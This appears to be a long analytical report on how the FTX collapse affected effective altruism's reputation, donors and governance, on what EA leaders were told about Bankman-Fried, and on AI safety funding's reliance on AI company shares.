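Most people outside EA had not heard of it, let alone of its connection to FTX. Between November 2022 and February 2023, Rethink Priorities surveyed university students with no affiliation to EA. Of the 233 who had come across EA, 13 mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried, or 18 if indirect references are included, according to *How has FTX's collapse impacted EA?* (2023), a compilation of survey results and activity data posted on the EA Forum that October.

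Both counts come from questions that asked students what effective altruism means and where they had first heard of it. A student who thought less of EA because of FTX could answer both without mentioning FTX. The counts therefore show that few students thought of FTX first when they thought of EA, but not that few thought less of EA because of it.

Rethink Priorities also surveyed American adults before the collapse and again in February and March 2023. About 99 percent of those who knew of EA did not mention FTX, and their attitudes to EA were positive, perhaps slightly more so than before. The few who knew of both had much worse attitudes to EA, by about 1.5 standard deviations, although that estimate is very uncertain. In May 2023, organisers of university EA groups told CEA that they had few worries about their image on campus and very little concern about FTX.

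None of these samples covers the people EA most wanted to recruit, such as machine-learning researchers, technology workers in the San Francisco Bay Area and academics in relevant fields. These people were far more likely than the average American to have heard of both EA and FTX. Because the group is so small, a national survey can show almost no damage even if EA's reputation has suffered badly within it. An EA Forum user asked in 2023 whether anyone had studied this group, and the person who replied knew of no plans to do so.

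### Pledges, donors and readers in 2023

The compilation's author thought the surveys understated the collapse's effects, so he or she looked at what people had done. The most striking figure was for new signups to Giving What We Can's 10% Pledge, a lifelong commitment to give at least a tenth of one's income to effective charities. Monthly signups were about 70 percent lower in 2023 than in 2022.

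That figure is probably too high for the year as a whole. Its count for April to September 2023, taken from the charity's website, was only 131 new pledges. Giving What We Can later reported about 600 for all of 2023, so either most of the year's pledges came in the other six months or the earlier count missed some. It also reported that the average pledge rate across 2023 and 2024 was about 40 percent lower than in 2020 to 2022. With about 900 pledges in 2024, this implies about 1,250 a year before the collapse and a fall of about half in 2023.

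The EA Newsletter, which CEA sends out, gained an average of 289 subscribers a month from June 2020 to the start of November 2022. From December 2022 to September 2023 it lost an average of 153 a month. CEA then found an error in its data and raised the September total from 58,136 to 58,742, which would reduce the average loss to roughly 85 a month. CEA's staff said the list had been at a standstill since the middle of the year. The newsletter lost only 1 or 2 percent of its subscribers, so the bigger change was that it stopped growing.

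From its founding in 2017 to November 2022, EA Funds had more donors every month than in the same month a year earlier. In 2023, it had about 10 percent fewer donors than a year earlier at the start of the year, and 20 percent fewer by September. The decline first showed in the 2022 giving season, when December brought only 6 percent more donors than November, compared with 36 percent more on average in the previous five years. With the usual rise, December 2022 would have had about 28 percent more donors than it did.

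The amount donated began to fall before the number of donors did. In the first nine months of 2023, donations through EA Funds were 23 percent below the same period of 2022 and 57 percent below that of 2021. These figures imply that donations had already fallen by about 44 percent between 2021 and 2022, before FTX failed. The first nine months of 2021 were unusually good, and the markets had fallen since. The number of donors kept rising while the amount donated fell, and declined only after November 2022, so it is much better evidence of an effect from FTX.

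Activity on the EA Forum also stopped growing. In October 2022 the Forum had 143 percent more monthly logged-in users than a year earlier, but in August 2023 it had about the same number as in August 2022. Conference attendance is harder to interpret. EA Global in London grew in 2023, the main conference in the Bay Area shrank, and a regional conference in Berlin had a smaller budget and limited its numbers. CEA selects attendees, so applications would have been a better measure, but the compilation's author could not obtain them.

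### What a before-and-after comparison can show

Any estimate of FTX's effect on these figures depends on which period is used as a baseline for what would have happened without the collapse. The second half of 2022 is a poor baseline. MacAskill published *What We Owe the Future*, a popular book on longtermism, that August with a large publicity campaign. Monthly visits to the home page of EA's main website, which had long been between 10,000 and 20,000, reached about 50,000 in October. Pledges and subscriptions would probably have fallen after that peak even if FTX had not collapsed.

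In reply to *How has FTX's collapse impacted EA?*, the head of Giving What We Can noted that pledges rise after publicity, at the end of the year and around the New Year, so the compilation's choice of months exaggerated the fall. But he also found in daily figures that new pledges and new donors dropped sharply in mid-November 2022. A slow return to normal after a book launch would not produce such a sudden drop.

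The charity had also paused all its giving-season campaigns around the time of the collapse, because the board of Effective Ventures told it to for legal reasons. CEA and other EA organisations cut back on outreach too. FTX caused these cuts, so any estimate of the total harm it did should include them, but an estimate of lost trust should not, because someone who never saw a pledge campaign has not rejected EA.

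Separate figures for arrivals and departures would help to distinguish disillusionment from reduced outreach by EA organisations. Disillusionment would lead more readers to unsubscribe and more regular donors to stop giving, while reduced outreach would mainly lower the number of new readers and donors. The compilation calls for these figures, but the public series for the newsletter and EA Funds give only totals. The clearest evidence that trust mattered is that, in Giving What We Can's experience, committed members, including well-known ones, had become less willing to recommend it.

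Later scandals make it harder to isolate the effect of the collapse in data from after December 2022. In early 2023 they included an old offensive email by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a case of sexual misconduct by a prominent member, and reports that EA leaders had received warnings about Bankman-Fried. Allegations that Nonlinear had mistreated employees followed in September. These scandals came too late to explain the survey answers from December 2022 or the drop in pledges that November, but they may explain part of the weakness that followed. The head of Giving What We Can thought that the problems had made one another worse.

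The compilation argued that FTX was the main cause because so many series turned at the same time. Inflation and falling crypto prices had begun much earlier, and they could hardly explain why people spent less time on a forum. This is a good argument about timing, but the number of series makes it look stronger than it is, because they were not all independent. For example, the newsletter's main sign-up link was on a web page introducing EA, so fewer visits to that page would mean fewer subscribers. Visits to the page had also been declining before the book came out.

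Growing public interest in AI worked against the collapse's effect on recruitment. Google searches for existential risk from AI were on course to rise by 269 percent in 2023, while searches for effective altruism were falling by 21 percent. The movement had warned about AI for years and might have expected a surge of recruits after the release of ChatGPT, so flat recruitment numbers that year could hide a real loss.

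### The exception of 80,000 Hours

80,000 Hours kept growing, although it was at least as closely associated with EA as Giving What We Can. A member of its outreach team replied to the compilation with quarterly figures showing that website visits, newsletter sign-ups, podcast listening and applications for career advice had all dipped in the first half of 2023 and recovered by the third quarter. She thought lower interest in EA after FTX was one plausible reason for the dip, along with very low marketing spending at the end of 2022 and the exceptional growth before it.

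Annual figures from 80,000 Hours show no lasting damage. Between 2022 and 2023 its newsletter list grew by 54 percent, website visits by 31 percent and applications for advice by 40 percent.

Much of this growth came from paid marketing. 80,000 Hours spent $4.8 million over two and a half years on social media advertisements and sponsorship of YouTube videos. In 2025 it concluded that the advertisements were not attracting its most promising users as cheaply as it wanted, and decided to cut its marketing budget from about $3 million a year to $1 million. It also credited a record quarter for web traffic to its own outreach rather than to heavy media coverage of EA at the time. These results show that an EA organisation could still find a large audience by paying to reach one, but they are weak evidence of whether existing members trusted EA's leaders.

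Podcast listening is consistent with a temporary slowdown. It grew by 40 percent in 2022, 11 percent in 2023 and 22 percent in 2024, although the number of episodes also varied and the podcast moved into video in late 2024.

### Were the effects mild or severe?

In June 2023, Ben West, then interim managing director of CEA, introduced a set of survey results by concluding that FTX had not changed attitudes to EA very much overall. An author of the December survey similarly thought that the loss of morale was fairly limited. Others found the same figures alarming. One commenter pointed out that people who rate a community at 3 out of 10 don't usually stay to answer its surveys, so averages on such scales run from about 7 to 9.5. A fall of half a point would then be a fifth of that range, and a fall of a full point would be two-fifths.

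The disagreement was partly about whom the conclusion described. West explained in October that he had mainly meant the public, most of whom did not know what EA was. His conclusion was reasonable for them but too mild for members, given how many had lost trust in the leadership or become reluctant to identify with EA publicly. West also expected the next survey to find members' opinions moving back towards their earlier level, but satisfaction was slightly lower.

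CEA's growth estimates seemed to support the milder reading. Across a range of EA and related projects, measures of first contact, such as newsletter subscriptions and web visits, were on course to grow by 30 percent in 2023, after growing by 73 percent in 2022. But some of the 2023 growth could be left over from the year before. If a mailing list grows steadily from 100 to 200 people in one year and stays at 200 throughout the next, its average size rises by a third in the second year, even though the list didn't grow that year. The overall estimate also included the 80,000 Hours newsletter, which was growing quickly with the help of paid advertising.

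The more alarming forecasts have not come true either. The compilation predicted that things would get worse as Bankman-Fried's trial and films about him made his connection to effective altruism more widely known. Several measures stayed weak through 2024, but by 2025 most of those with recent data were rising.

| Measure | Around the collapse | 2023 | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| New 10% pledges | About 1,250 a year, 2020–2022 | About 600 | 1,080 in 2025 |
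| EA Newsletter subscribers | About 59,500 in December 2022 | 58,742 in September | Nearly 64,000 in early 2026 |
| Donors to EA Funds | Rising every year | 10 to 20 percent fewer than in 2022 | Still falling in early 2024 |
| EA Forum users | Monthly users up 143 percent in a year | Monthly users flat by August | Annual users up 1 percent in 2025 |
| EA Global attendance | High in 2022 | Projected to fall 21 percent | Up 28 percent in 2025, to 2,943 |
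| 80,000 Hours newsletter subscribers | 279,037 at the end of 2022 | 428,532 at year end | 562,535 at the end of 2024 |

CEA counted 20 to 25 percent more people taking part in its programmes in 2025 than in 2024, after two years of moderate decline. Its spending was almost unchanged on a comparable basis, so its growth, unlike that of 80,000 Hours, did not come from a much larger budget. The Forum is the main exception to the recovery.

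Giving What We Can reported a 24 percent increase in new 10% pledges in 2025, but the total was still below the average for 2020 to 2022. Its chief growth officer, Klijnstra (2026), gave a target of about 1,500 new pledges for 2026, which would roughly match the charity's best growth so far. Giving What We Can's *A powerful community of effective givers* lists 11,028 pledgers, but many of them may no longer be giving. Only about 30 percent of pledgers still record donations with the charity five years after they start, though recording is optional.

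### Harm to organisations without FTX money

Giving What We Can provides the best evidence of contagion. It did not rely on FTX for income, yet new pledges dropped within days of the collapse. Some of the harm arose because Effective Ventures made Giving What We Can pause its campaigns, and some because supporters were reluctant to recommend it. A separate charity with no FTX money would have had no reason to pause its campaigns.

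The loss of donors to EA Funds is weaker evidence of lost trust. The FTX estate had a claim on Effective Ventures, so a donor who still trusted EA completely might have preferred to give elsewhere until the legal position was clear.

In the December 2022 survey, respondents who prioritised global poverty and mental health were more worried about EA after the collapse than those who favoured longtermist causes, and more inclined to stop associating with it. FTX had given far more to longtermist work, so if respondents had been reacting only to lost grants, the longtermists would have been more worried. The global poverty and mental health group may have resented sharing the blame for a donor who had done little for their causes, or they may already have been unhappy with the movement's turn towards longtermism. Either way, the scandal weakened support for EA among people whose causes had lost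 little money.

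## Testimony and investigations: who was warned and why the donor was trusted

Nearly a third of the members surveyed in December 2022 had substantially lost trust in EA's leaders. Some of those leaders had known Bankman-Fried for almost a decade, and his former colleagues had complained to them about him years before FTX failed. The best evidence on whether EA's mistake about its donor was shared is what the leaders heard and whom they believed when they decided that it did not matter.

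### The split at Alameda

In early April 2018, four Alameda executives called Bankman-Fried into a conference room in Berkeley, offered to buy him out if he stepped down as chief executive, and threatened to quit if he refused. He left without answering. The next day he turned them down, and the four resigned along with about half of the firm's 30 employees. This account comes from TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*, published in March 2023 and based on interviews with seven people and documents from the period.

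In a document prepared for the meeting, the executives accused Bankman-Fried of gross negligence, "misreporting numbers" and failing to tell investors about poor results. They did not trust him to meet investors alone, because he would "lie, and distort the truth for his own gain". Naia Bouscal, a software engineer who left, told TIME that Alameda had no clear record of its trades and did not know how much money it had. Some early executives also believed he had agreed to hold 40 percent of the firm and then registered himself as its only owner.

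Tara Mac Aulay, who co-founded Alameda with Sam Bankman-Fried, wrote after the collapse that she had left partly over "risk management and business ethics", Fortune (2022) reported. The investor Alexander Pack told the magazine that Alameda had lost around $15 million through trading errors, including a position its executives forgot to close, and that they took months to be open about the losses.

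Ben West, who later ran CEA for a time, also quit in 2018 but remembers the firm as less sinister. In *Some Comments on the Recent FTX TIME Article*, West (2023) calls Bankman-Fried a bad chief executive who never prepared for their meetings, and recalls that Alameda earned less in his three months there than it would have by holding bitcoin. But he was more than 80 percent confident that the ownership dispute was more complicated than TIME implied. When West left, nobody had yet signed anything about his own shares, but Alameda paid him their value in cash, which he thought was perhaps fairer than an average start-up would have been.

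### Who heard about it

Four people who knew of the conversations told TIME that Mac Aulay and others warned MacAskill, Beckstead and Karnofsky about Bankman-Fried in the weeks before the confrontation and in the months after it. They raised concerns about his honesty, his seizure of full control and his relationships with subordinates. At least three people warned MacAskill personally in 2018 and 2019. TIME's sources said that the leaders played down the complaints or treated them as a typical start-up quarrel. One senior figure wrote in an email that MacAskill had dismissed them as "rumor".

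Bankman-Fried was on the board of CEA's American charity at the time. Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018* reported that the trustees considered the allegations in 2018 and took no action. TIME describes a 2019 internal investigation, conducted partly by MacAskill, that may be the same episode. Bankman-Fried left the board in 2019.

MacAskill (2024) explains the departure differently in *Personal reflections on FTX*. An employee had suggested that Bankman-Fried step down because he brought no unusual skills to the board and because CEA by then employed people who had left Alameda unhappy with him. MacAskill had also asked an investor involved in the dispute whether to remove him, and the investor saw no need.

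MacAskill's account of the warnings is also milder than TIME's. He writes that he heard of the dispute only afterwards, and that the people who left called Bankman-Fried reckless, uninterested in management, bad at handling conflict and unwilling to accept a lower return. These complaints concern competence and appetite for risk, and MacAskill does not say whether anyone also told him that Bankman-Fried was dishonest. *We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership has handled SBF and FTX*, a 2024 EA Forum post, argues that this omission would be misleading if TIME is right. MacAskill asked several people who had left Alameda, or reduced their investment in it, to check his account, and they said it was accurate. But they may not be the people who spoke to TIME, and different people may have told him different things.

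Beckstead declined to answer TIME's detailed questions, and Karnofsky did not respond to those it sent him. Beckstead does not appear to have published an account since. This is the largest gap in the record, because he ran the foundation and had more reason than anyone else in EA to examine where its money came from.

### Poor conduct and fraud

None of the people who complained in 2018 and 2019 say they warned of a specific crime. They could not have reported the theft of FTX deposits, because FTX did not yet exist when they left Alameda. One of them told TIME there had been no "smoking gun".

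The planning document comes closest to an accusation of fraud, because lying to investors about results can be a crime, but TIME does not establish that any EA leader saw it. Bouscal also recalled that Bankman-Fried treated all of Alameda's money as a single pool. One reader of MacAskill's post saw this as an early sign of fraud. Another replied that a firm trading on its own account does not need to separate its money, and that the practice became dangerous only once customers' deposits passed through Alameda. The second reader is right about the pool, but the point does not apply to the misreported numbers.

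The leaders therefore had reason to doubt Bankman-Fried's honesty and bookkeeping, but no evidence that he was stealing. Their doubts would not have justified going to the police, but they were relevant to how warmly to recommend him and how far charities should rely on his money. When Elon Musk was buying Twitter in 2022, MacAskill offered to introduce him to Bankman-Fried, and answered "Very much so!" when Musk asked whether he vouched for Bankman-Fried.

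Other people had concerns that did not come from the 2018 dispute. One commenter on *Personal reflections on FTX* had estimated in November 2021 that FTX's customers had a 10 percent chance per year of losing their money through hacks or bad investments, and had lowered the estimate to 5 percent by March 2022. The commenter told someone that FTX was spending its dollars recklessly and buying its own tokens to support their price, but later found that this person had forgotten most of it. Despite these worries, the commenter did not suspect theft, and lost some savings kept on FTX.

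About six months before the collapse, Peter Wildeford of Rethink Priorities publicly noted the risk to EA's reputation. In July 2022, someone told a private Slack group of EA leaders that a person in government was investigating Bankman-Fried for a crime, and that his reputation might get "much, much worse". The New Yorker, which reported the message, quoted a member of the group who remembered "surprisingly little engagement". MacAskill told the magazine that he did not recall seeing the message. Two years later, according to the forum post calling for an investigation, no EA leader had publicly acknowledged the warning except to deny having seen it.

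By the time of the July message, the Future Fund had promised well over $100 million, so even an unconfirmed report of a criminal investigation into the donor was a good reason for grantees to ask how they would manage without him. That was true even though the message was vague, its author presented the matter as a public relations problem, and an investigation does not prove guilt.

### The Mintz investigation

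In December 2022, Effective Ventures (EV) commissioned the American law firm Mintz to investigate EV's relationship with FTX. Zachary Robinson, who became chief executive of EV's American charity a month later, explains the investigation's purposes in *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* (Robinson, 2024). EV wanted to know the facts in case the FTX estate sued, to show the Charity Commission that it was dealing with the problem, and to find out whether anyone in an influential position had done wrong.

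Mintz's lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents, finishing in September 2023. EV published their central finding that December in *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV*: they had found no evidence that any employee, project leader or trustee of EV knew of the criminal fraud. EV released nothing more, saying that doing so could expose people who had spoken in confidence and waive legal protections. The legal fees for the investigation and related work were more than $750,000.

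The finding is useful because it rests on private messages that no journalist has seen in such numbers. But there was little disagreement on this point, as most critics did not think EA's leaders knew about the theft. They wanted to know who had heard the 2018 complaints, what those people did about them, and what checks EV made before taking FTX's money. EV's statement does not cover these questions, or people who worked only for other organisations, such as Karnofsky at Open Philanthropy.

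Rebecca Kagan resigned from EV's board in 2023 over what she described as extensive mistakes before and after the collapse. In her view, some leaders ignored warning signs about Bankman-Fried, promoted him as a good person, and took no interest in reform once the fraud came out. She later called for an outside investigation with public results.

Robinson doubts that a public investigation would work, because anything new would have to come from people with legal or personal reasons to keep quiet. They would speak only in confidence, so the investigator couldn't publish enough to convince sceptics. Robinson also thinks many people wouldn't trust an investigator from inside EA, and that an outsider would struggle to understand it. Supporters of an investigation reply that a public report can give the outline of events, and many of the details, without exposing innocent people.

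Robinson's argument is persuasive about who deserves blame but weaker on questions of procedure. CEA had written rules for checking donors by February 2021, after an earlier cryptocurrency donor, Ben Delo, got into legal trouble. Whether CEA followed them with Bankman-Fried is a matter of record, and EV could disclose the answer without betraying a confidence.

The investigation also delayed other testimony. MacAskill had a blog post ready in March 2023, but Mintz's lawyers feared that it would influence witnesses. He recalls them saying that the draft came close to making them consider resigning. EV, where he was still a trustee, generally followed their advice. His account appeared in April 2024, almost a year and a half after the collapse, when people remembered less and held firmer opinions.

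### Why people trusted him

MacAskill gives several reasons why he had set aside the 2018 complaints by late 2021. The people who left had expected Alameda to fail, but it had apparently made billions. Leading investment firms had backed FTX. The investor closest to the dispute had kept money in Alameda, though less than before. In 2022, people with old grievances against Bankman-Fried advised the Future Fund, accepted its grants or traded on FTX, and one had most of his life savings there. A former employee later wrote about simply conceding defeat after being so wrong about the company's prospects.

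Nearly all of these seemingly separate reasons depend on FTX's apparent success. Former staff changed their minds because the company was thriving and famous investors had put money into it. MacAskill then took their change of mind as further reassurance. The commenter who had put the risk to customers at 10 percent lowered it partly because the investment firm Sequoia had bought in and FTX had passed an audit. People were getting the same misleading signal by several routes, and each of them could count the others' confidence as new evidence.

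FTX's success refuted the forecast that Alameda would collapse quickly, but it was poor evidence that Bankman-Fried was honest, because a dishonest exchange can also grow fast and report large profits. Another commenter objected that the former staff's behaviour in 2022 proved nothing, since staying close to FTX meant keeping access to its money. That is a fair point about those who took grants, but the person who left his savings on the exchange must have thought them safe.

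MacAskill questioned two people himself, but neither conversation was an independent check of the business. Before advising the fund, he asked a successful cryptocurrency investor outside EA about Bankman-Fried, and the investor replied, "He is a god." He also asked Nishad Singh, who later pleaded guilty to fraud, why FTX's leaders lived in a luxury apartment complex in the Bahamas. Singh said there was hardly anywhere else suitable for staff moving from the United States.

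Few people in the movement seem to have thought such a check was their job. Beckstead was the obvious person to make one, and a reader of MacAskill's interviews concluded that MacAskill had deferred to him. Someone else took concerns to CEA's community health team, which mainly dealt with problems between individuals and was short-staffed. A member of a later group on EA reform doubted that any EA body outside FTX would have taken responsibility for a serious investigation, costing $60,000 or more. This person had the impression that Open Philanthropy did not see investigating as its job and that CEA was receiving FTX's money.

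It is less certain how far ordinary grantees deferred to MacAskill and Beckstead, because hardly any have described what they checked or whose word they took. At least one organisation, Our World in Data, made its own decision and refused the fund's money. Its trustees may not have suspected fraud, but their refusal shows that a charity could examine the same donor and reach a different conclusion.

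People also took endorsements, such as FTX's audit, as proof that somebody had looked closely. A commenter on West's post pointed out that the auditors had not examined FTX's internal controls, which were its worst weakness. MacAskill now thinks it would have helped a lot to know how badly FTX was run, with no functioning board, no risk department and no chief financial officer. A charity considering a partnership can ask who sits on the board, even if it cannot easily find a hidden debt of $8 billion. In July 2024, critics were still asking what checks Beckstead had made before the fund's launch.

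Beckstead and MacAskill, the trustees best placed to advise EV about FTX, were working with Bankman-Fried. His ties to EV's projects predated that work. Around 2017, before he founded Alameda, he was among the four largest donors to 80,000 Hours and had given at least a tenth of all the money it had raised. The Charity Commission was satisfied with how EV's trustees handled conflicts of interest, and no public evidence shows that either man hid a doubt about FTX. But advisers who spend the year planning how to give away a donor's money have little reason to ask where it comes from. Robinson adds that EV's board members did not usually urge one another to step aside.

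Testimony conflicts on the risks of criticising Bankman-Fried. One early Alameda employee told TIME that his standing in EA and his friendship with MacAskill discouraged people who hoped to work for EA organisations from speaking up. A person who did warn others recalled Bankman-Fried saying, "I could destroy you." Bouscal said that MacAskill took Bankman-Fried's side and "basically threatened" Mac Aulay in a conversation in late 2018. In an interview for Clearer Thinking's *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF / FTX scandal?* (2024), MacAskill said that he had contacted the person concerned, who remembered a heated conversation but did not think he had meant to intimidate anyone. MacAskill also remembered the conversation as being about something other than Alameda.

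Bankman-Fried did not object when West told job applicants why they should not join Alameda, and West's severance agreement left him free to criticise the firm. West later took a senior post at CEA, so criticism did not end every career. But his warnings to a few applicants threatened Bankman-Fried far less than a co-founder's accusations did. Mac Aulay was also easier to dismiss, because some EA leaders already distrusted her after disputes when she ran CEA. The record is also unlikely to include anyone who kept quiet out of fear.

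The testimony suggests that EA's leaders and Alameda's former staff shared a judgment and treated one another's confidence as evidence for it. It offers less support for this in the wider community, where many members may have formed a favourable opinion from the same press coverage without deferring to anyone.

### Professional investors missed it too

The main defence of EA's leaders is that people with better access and more of their own money at risk also missed the fraud. Outside investors, including Sequoia, SoftBank and the Ontario teachers' pension fund, put about $2 billion into FTX. Professional traders kept working capital on the exchange, and many employees kept their savings there. In March 2022, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 1.3 percent chance that FTX would default on any customer funds within the year. Anyone who had foreseen the collapse could have made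 millions by betting on it.

Jeff Kaufman, an effective altruist whose own work FTX may have partly funded, accepted some of this in November 2022 but thought it let EA off too easily. Investment firms had spread their risk, but EA was counting on FTX for much of its future funding and had staked its reputation on the company. A movement that has held someone up as a model can lose more than an investor, who can lose only what it put in, and can end up worse off than if it had never heard of him. Kaufman noted that EA had members who evaluated companies for a living and could also have hired outsiders. He suspected that nobody evaluated FTX this way because it was nobody's job.

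Kaufman's reply justifies a more expensive investigation, but it does not show that one would have succeeded, and he did not claim that it would. The traders fit his argument less well than the investment firms do. They also missed the fraud, although they had not spread their risk in the same way and some stood to lose their businesses.

EA's leaders had one kind of information that most investors lacked. A reader of *A personal statement on FTX*, a forum post from after the collapse, pointed out that the fund's advisers knew Bankman-Fried and the people around him personally and had heard from the staff who left in 2018. But MacAskill has since come to distrust judgments of character as protection against fraud. Although people had misgivings about Bankman-Fried, everyone MacAskill heard from described Singh as kind and honest, and Singh took part in the fraud too. MacAskill would now give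 more weight to a company's governance and its managers' incentives. Investors could have asked about these as easily as EA's leaders could, and many evidently did not insist on good answers.

The investors' failure is therefore a good answer to the charge that EA should have detected the theft, but not to the charge that it should have been ready to lose the money. FTX's payments could have stopped because of a hack, a market crash, regulatory action or a change of heart. *To what extent and how did EA indirectly contribute to financial crime*, an anonymous review drafted in November 2022, maintains that the crucial issue was fraud rather than bankruptcy or risky bets. That is true for the customers and for questions about EA's moral responsibility. For a charity with salaries to pay, the cause of the loss mattered much less, although fraud made clawbacks more likely.

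Even the reassuring estimates of 2022 justified some preparation. If FTX had a 5 percent chance per year of losing its customers' money, a grantee expecting payments over two years faced about a one in ten chance that its donor would be ruined. At the Metaculus figure, the chance was still about one in forty. Both figures leave out other ways the payments could have ended.

Robinson describes how unprepared EV was. In 2022, some of its projects spent money that the FTX Foundation had promised but not yet paid, so they were drawing on EV's general funds. EV had no procedure for a project that ran out of money, and its only in-house lawyer had started in July and handled the British side. This fits the theory of a shared favourable judgment of the donor. But EV also managed its finances poorly in other respects, and it might have made the same mistakes with a donor nobody admired.

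### Governance before and after

James Fodor, a member of the EA community, argued in November 2022 that the movement as a whole did not value good governance enough. He pointed to earlier cases of poor oversight and record-keeping at organisations in and around it. People used to informal finances and passive boards at their own charities would be slow to see them as a danger at FTX.

Robinson's account of EV supports much of this criticism. By 2022 EV housed about a dozen projects, whose combined budgets later exceeded $100 million, but its systems were designed for a much smaller organisation. Neither of its two charities had a chief executive. Volunteer trustees made the major decisions and divided their time among all the projects.

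Others doubt that better governance is the remedy, or that it should go very far. One forum commenter thought that checking whether businesses are run responsibly was outside EA's scope. Another replied that charities generally examine their large donors, and that big universities have special teams for it. A third feared that too much caution would drive away entrepreneurial people, and wanted members to learn to confront reckless colleagues instead. Stronger boards at EA charities would probably not have exposed FTX, but even trustees who did not understand cryptocurrency could have forbidden spending money that had not arrived. Fodor's criticism therefore explains the damage afterwards better than the failure to detect the fraud.

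After the collapse, EV appointed a chief executive for each charity, hired more lawyers and experienced finance staff, and required projects to keep reserves. By October 2024, every trustee who had served in November 2022 had left. People disagree about how much of this turnover counts as reform. Robinson told The Washington Post that EV had reformed its governance by replacing leaders on its board and staff. But Kagan had left because she thought reform was lacking, and Habryka, who had asked repeatedly, knew of no staff leader who was dismissed over FTX.

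EV also began checking the background of everyone who gave or seemed likely to give more than $50,000, and it keeps a list of people whose money it will not accept. It now gives more weight to doubts about a donor's character, even without evidence of a crime. But the commercial database it uses relies mainly on legal cases and published reports of misconduct, and Bankman-Fried would have looked clean in early 2022. Robinson thinks the new checks would probably have missed the fraud, and that finding it would have taken at least an expert financial audit.

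The largest change was the decision in late 2023 to break up EV. Its projects, including CEA, 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can, were to become separate organisations over about two years, and several had done so by October 2024. One of Robinson's reasons was to stop legal, financial and reputational trouble from spreading between them. After the collapse, some projects had wanted their staff to speak openly about FTX, but a careless remark could have led to a lawsuit against EV, the charity that housed them all. EV therefore required all staff to get approval before speaking publicly about FTX, even those whose projects had no connection to it. Robinson believes this policy badly damaged the community's understanding of what had happened, though he is unsure whether it was a mistake.

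Separate organisations can each judge a donor for themselves, which makes a shared error less likely. But each has less money for checking donors and may not hear what the others have heard. The warnings about Bankman-Fried were scattered among people who did not compare them, and having more organisations will not bring such warnings together unless someone collects them.

Julia Wise, who led a project on reforming EA's institutions, researched ways to protect whistleblowers and wrote advice for the boards of EA organisations. The member of the reform group who doubted that anyone would have investigated FTX says the group also listed better investigative capacity as a possible project, but there was little interest in it. The member thinks the leaders of Open Philanthropy and CEA did not find what had happened with FTX very mysterious and did not expect it to happen again.

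These reforms did not change the source of funding. In 2023, about 80 percent of CEA's budget came from one team at Open Philanthropy. A separate board can protect CEA's money from another organisation's lawsuit, but it cannot replace that income. The same member doubted that any EA organisation had ever spent $60,000 investigating Moskovitz, and guessed that he might object if one did. Another commenter questioned whether such an investigation would be useful, since charities that depend so heavily on one funder might be unable to act on bad news. A third replied that the charities could at least spend more slowly and keep larger reserves, and that more people could earn to give.

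## Funding records since 2023: how dependent AI safety is on AI company shares

In November 2022, EA members proposed four remedies for the movement's reliance on two large donors: recruit more donors of every size, find more very rich ones, revive earning to give, and stop naming funds after their donors. Four years later, AI safety has more donors and far more potential money. But many of the new donors got rich from the same few AI companies, and the earlier donors also own shares in those companies.

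### The fate of the 2022 remedies

Recruiting small donors has worked least well. New pledges to Giving What We Can were still below their pre-collapse average in 2025. The *AI safety funder bulletin* reports that one training organisation started making fast grants in 2026, but it also warns of possible delays at a fund that gives $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals and new projects. Kettnaker, the Cambridge student, needed a grant of that size within three months, so a slow funder would have been little use to him.

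The search for rich donors went better. Open Philanthropy argued in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* that new funders could support areas and organisations that Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, was badly placed to fund. This is a good reason to seek new donors even if nobody fears a crash, because a dominant funder will avoid some strong projects.

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, partly to show that it now worked for many donors. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that it directed over $1 billion in 2025, over 50 percent more than in 2024, and that money from donors other than Good Ventures more than doubled. If the total grew by exactly half and the outside money doubled, the outside donors' share would have risen by a third, for example from 15 to 20 percent, with Good Ventures still providing the other 80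 percent.

Earning to give has revived at AI companies. Dina (2026) writes in *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy* that AI shares, particularly Anthropic's, could create the largest concentration of EA-aligned wealth since FTX. But an Anthropic engineer's donations, unlike an ordinary software engineer's, depend on the same share price as much of AI safety's other funding, so they add money without diversifying its sources much.

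The last remedy, and the easiest, was to use a name that doesn't refer to any donor or company. The name Coefficient Giving may limit the embarrassment if a donor is ever disgraced, but it doesn't change where the money comes from.

### Money granted, held, pledged and forecast

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. It raised more than $80 billion, the most any company has raised in an initial public offering. Most of the charitable money expected from this wealth is still in shares, and most of it is not pledged to AI safety.

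Grants are the firmest evidence. Moskovitz is the biggest funder of nonprofits devoted to AI safety, and he gives mainly through Coefficient Giving. Its exact share of the field's funding is unknown because some of its grants are not public. Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended about $34 million for 89 organisations in 2025, with 86 percent going to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. Coefficient Giving granted $36 million to a single AI safety organisation, Redwood Research, though that grant may cover several years. If Coefficient Giving spent even a fifth of its 2025 total on AI safety, it gave the field about seven times as much as Tallinn's fund did.

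Nonprofits also own AI company shares that they have not yet sold. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit from it personally. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit, but Bass (2026), a critic who wants Congress to investigate Anthropic, identifies it as the Good Ventures Foundation. He says the stake was worth $500 million in early 2025 and more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later, when it made up most of the foundation's portfolio.

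Bass's post is a polemic, but the amount is plausible for an early investor. It equals about 0.8 percent of Anthropic at the $965 billion valuation the company reached earlier in 2026. The same fraction would have been worth about $12 billion at the listing.

*How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that the OpenAI Foundation holds 26 percent of OpenAI, worth about $130 billion, and can appoint the company's board.

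Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares. At the listing, the pledge was worth $12 billion for every 1 percent of the company they collectively own. Anthropic has also matched early employees' donations three to one, so it supplies three-quarters of the money given this way. About half of its staff take part in donation matching.

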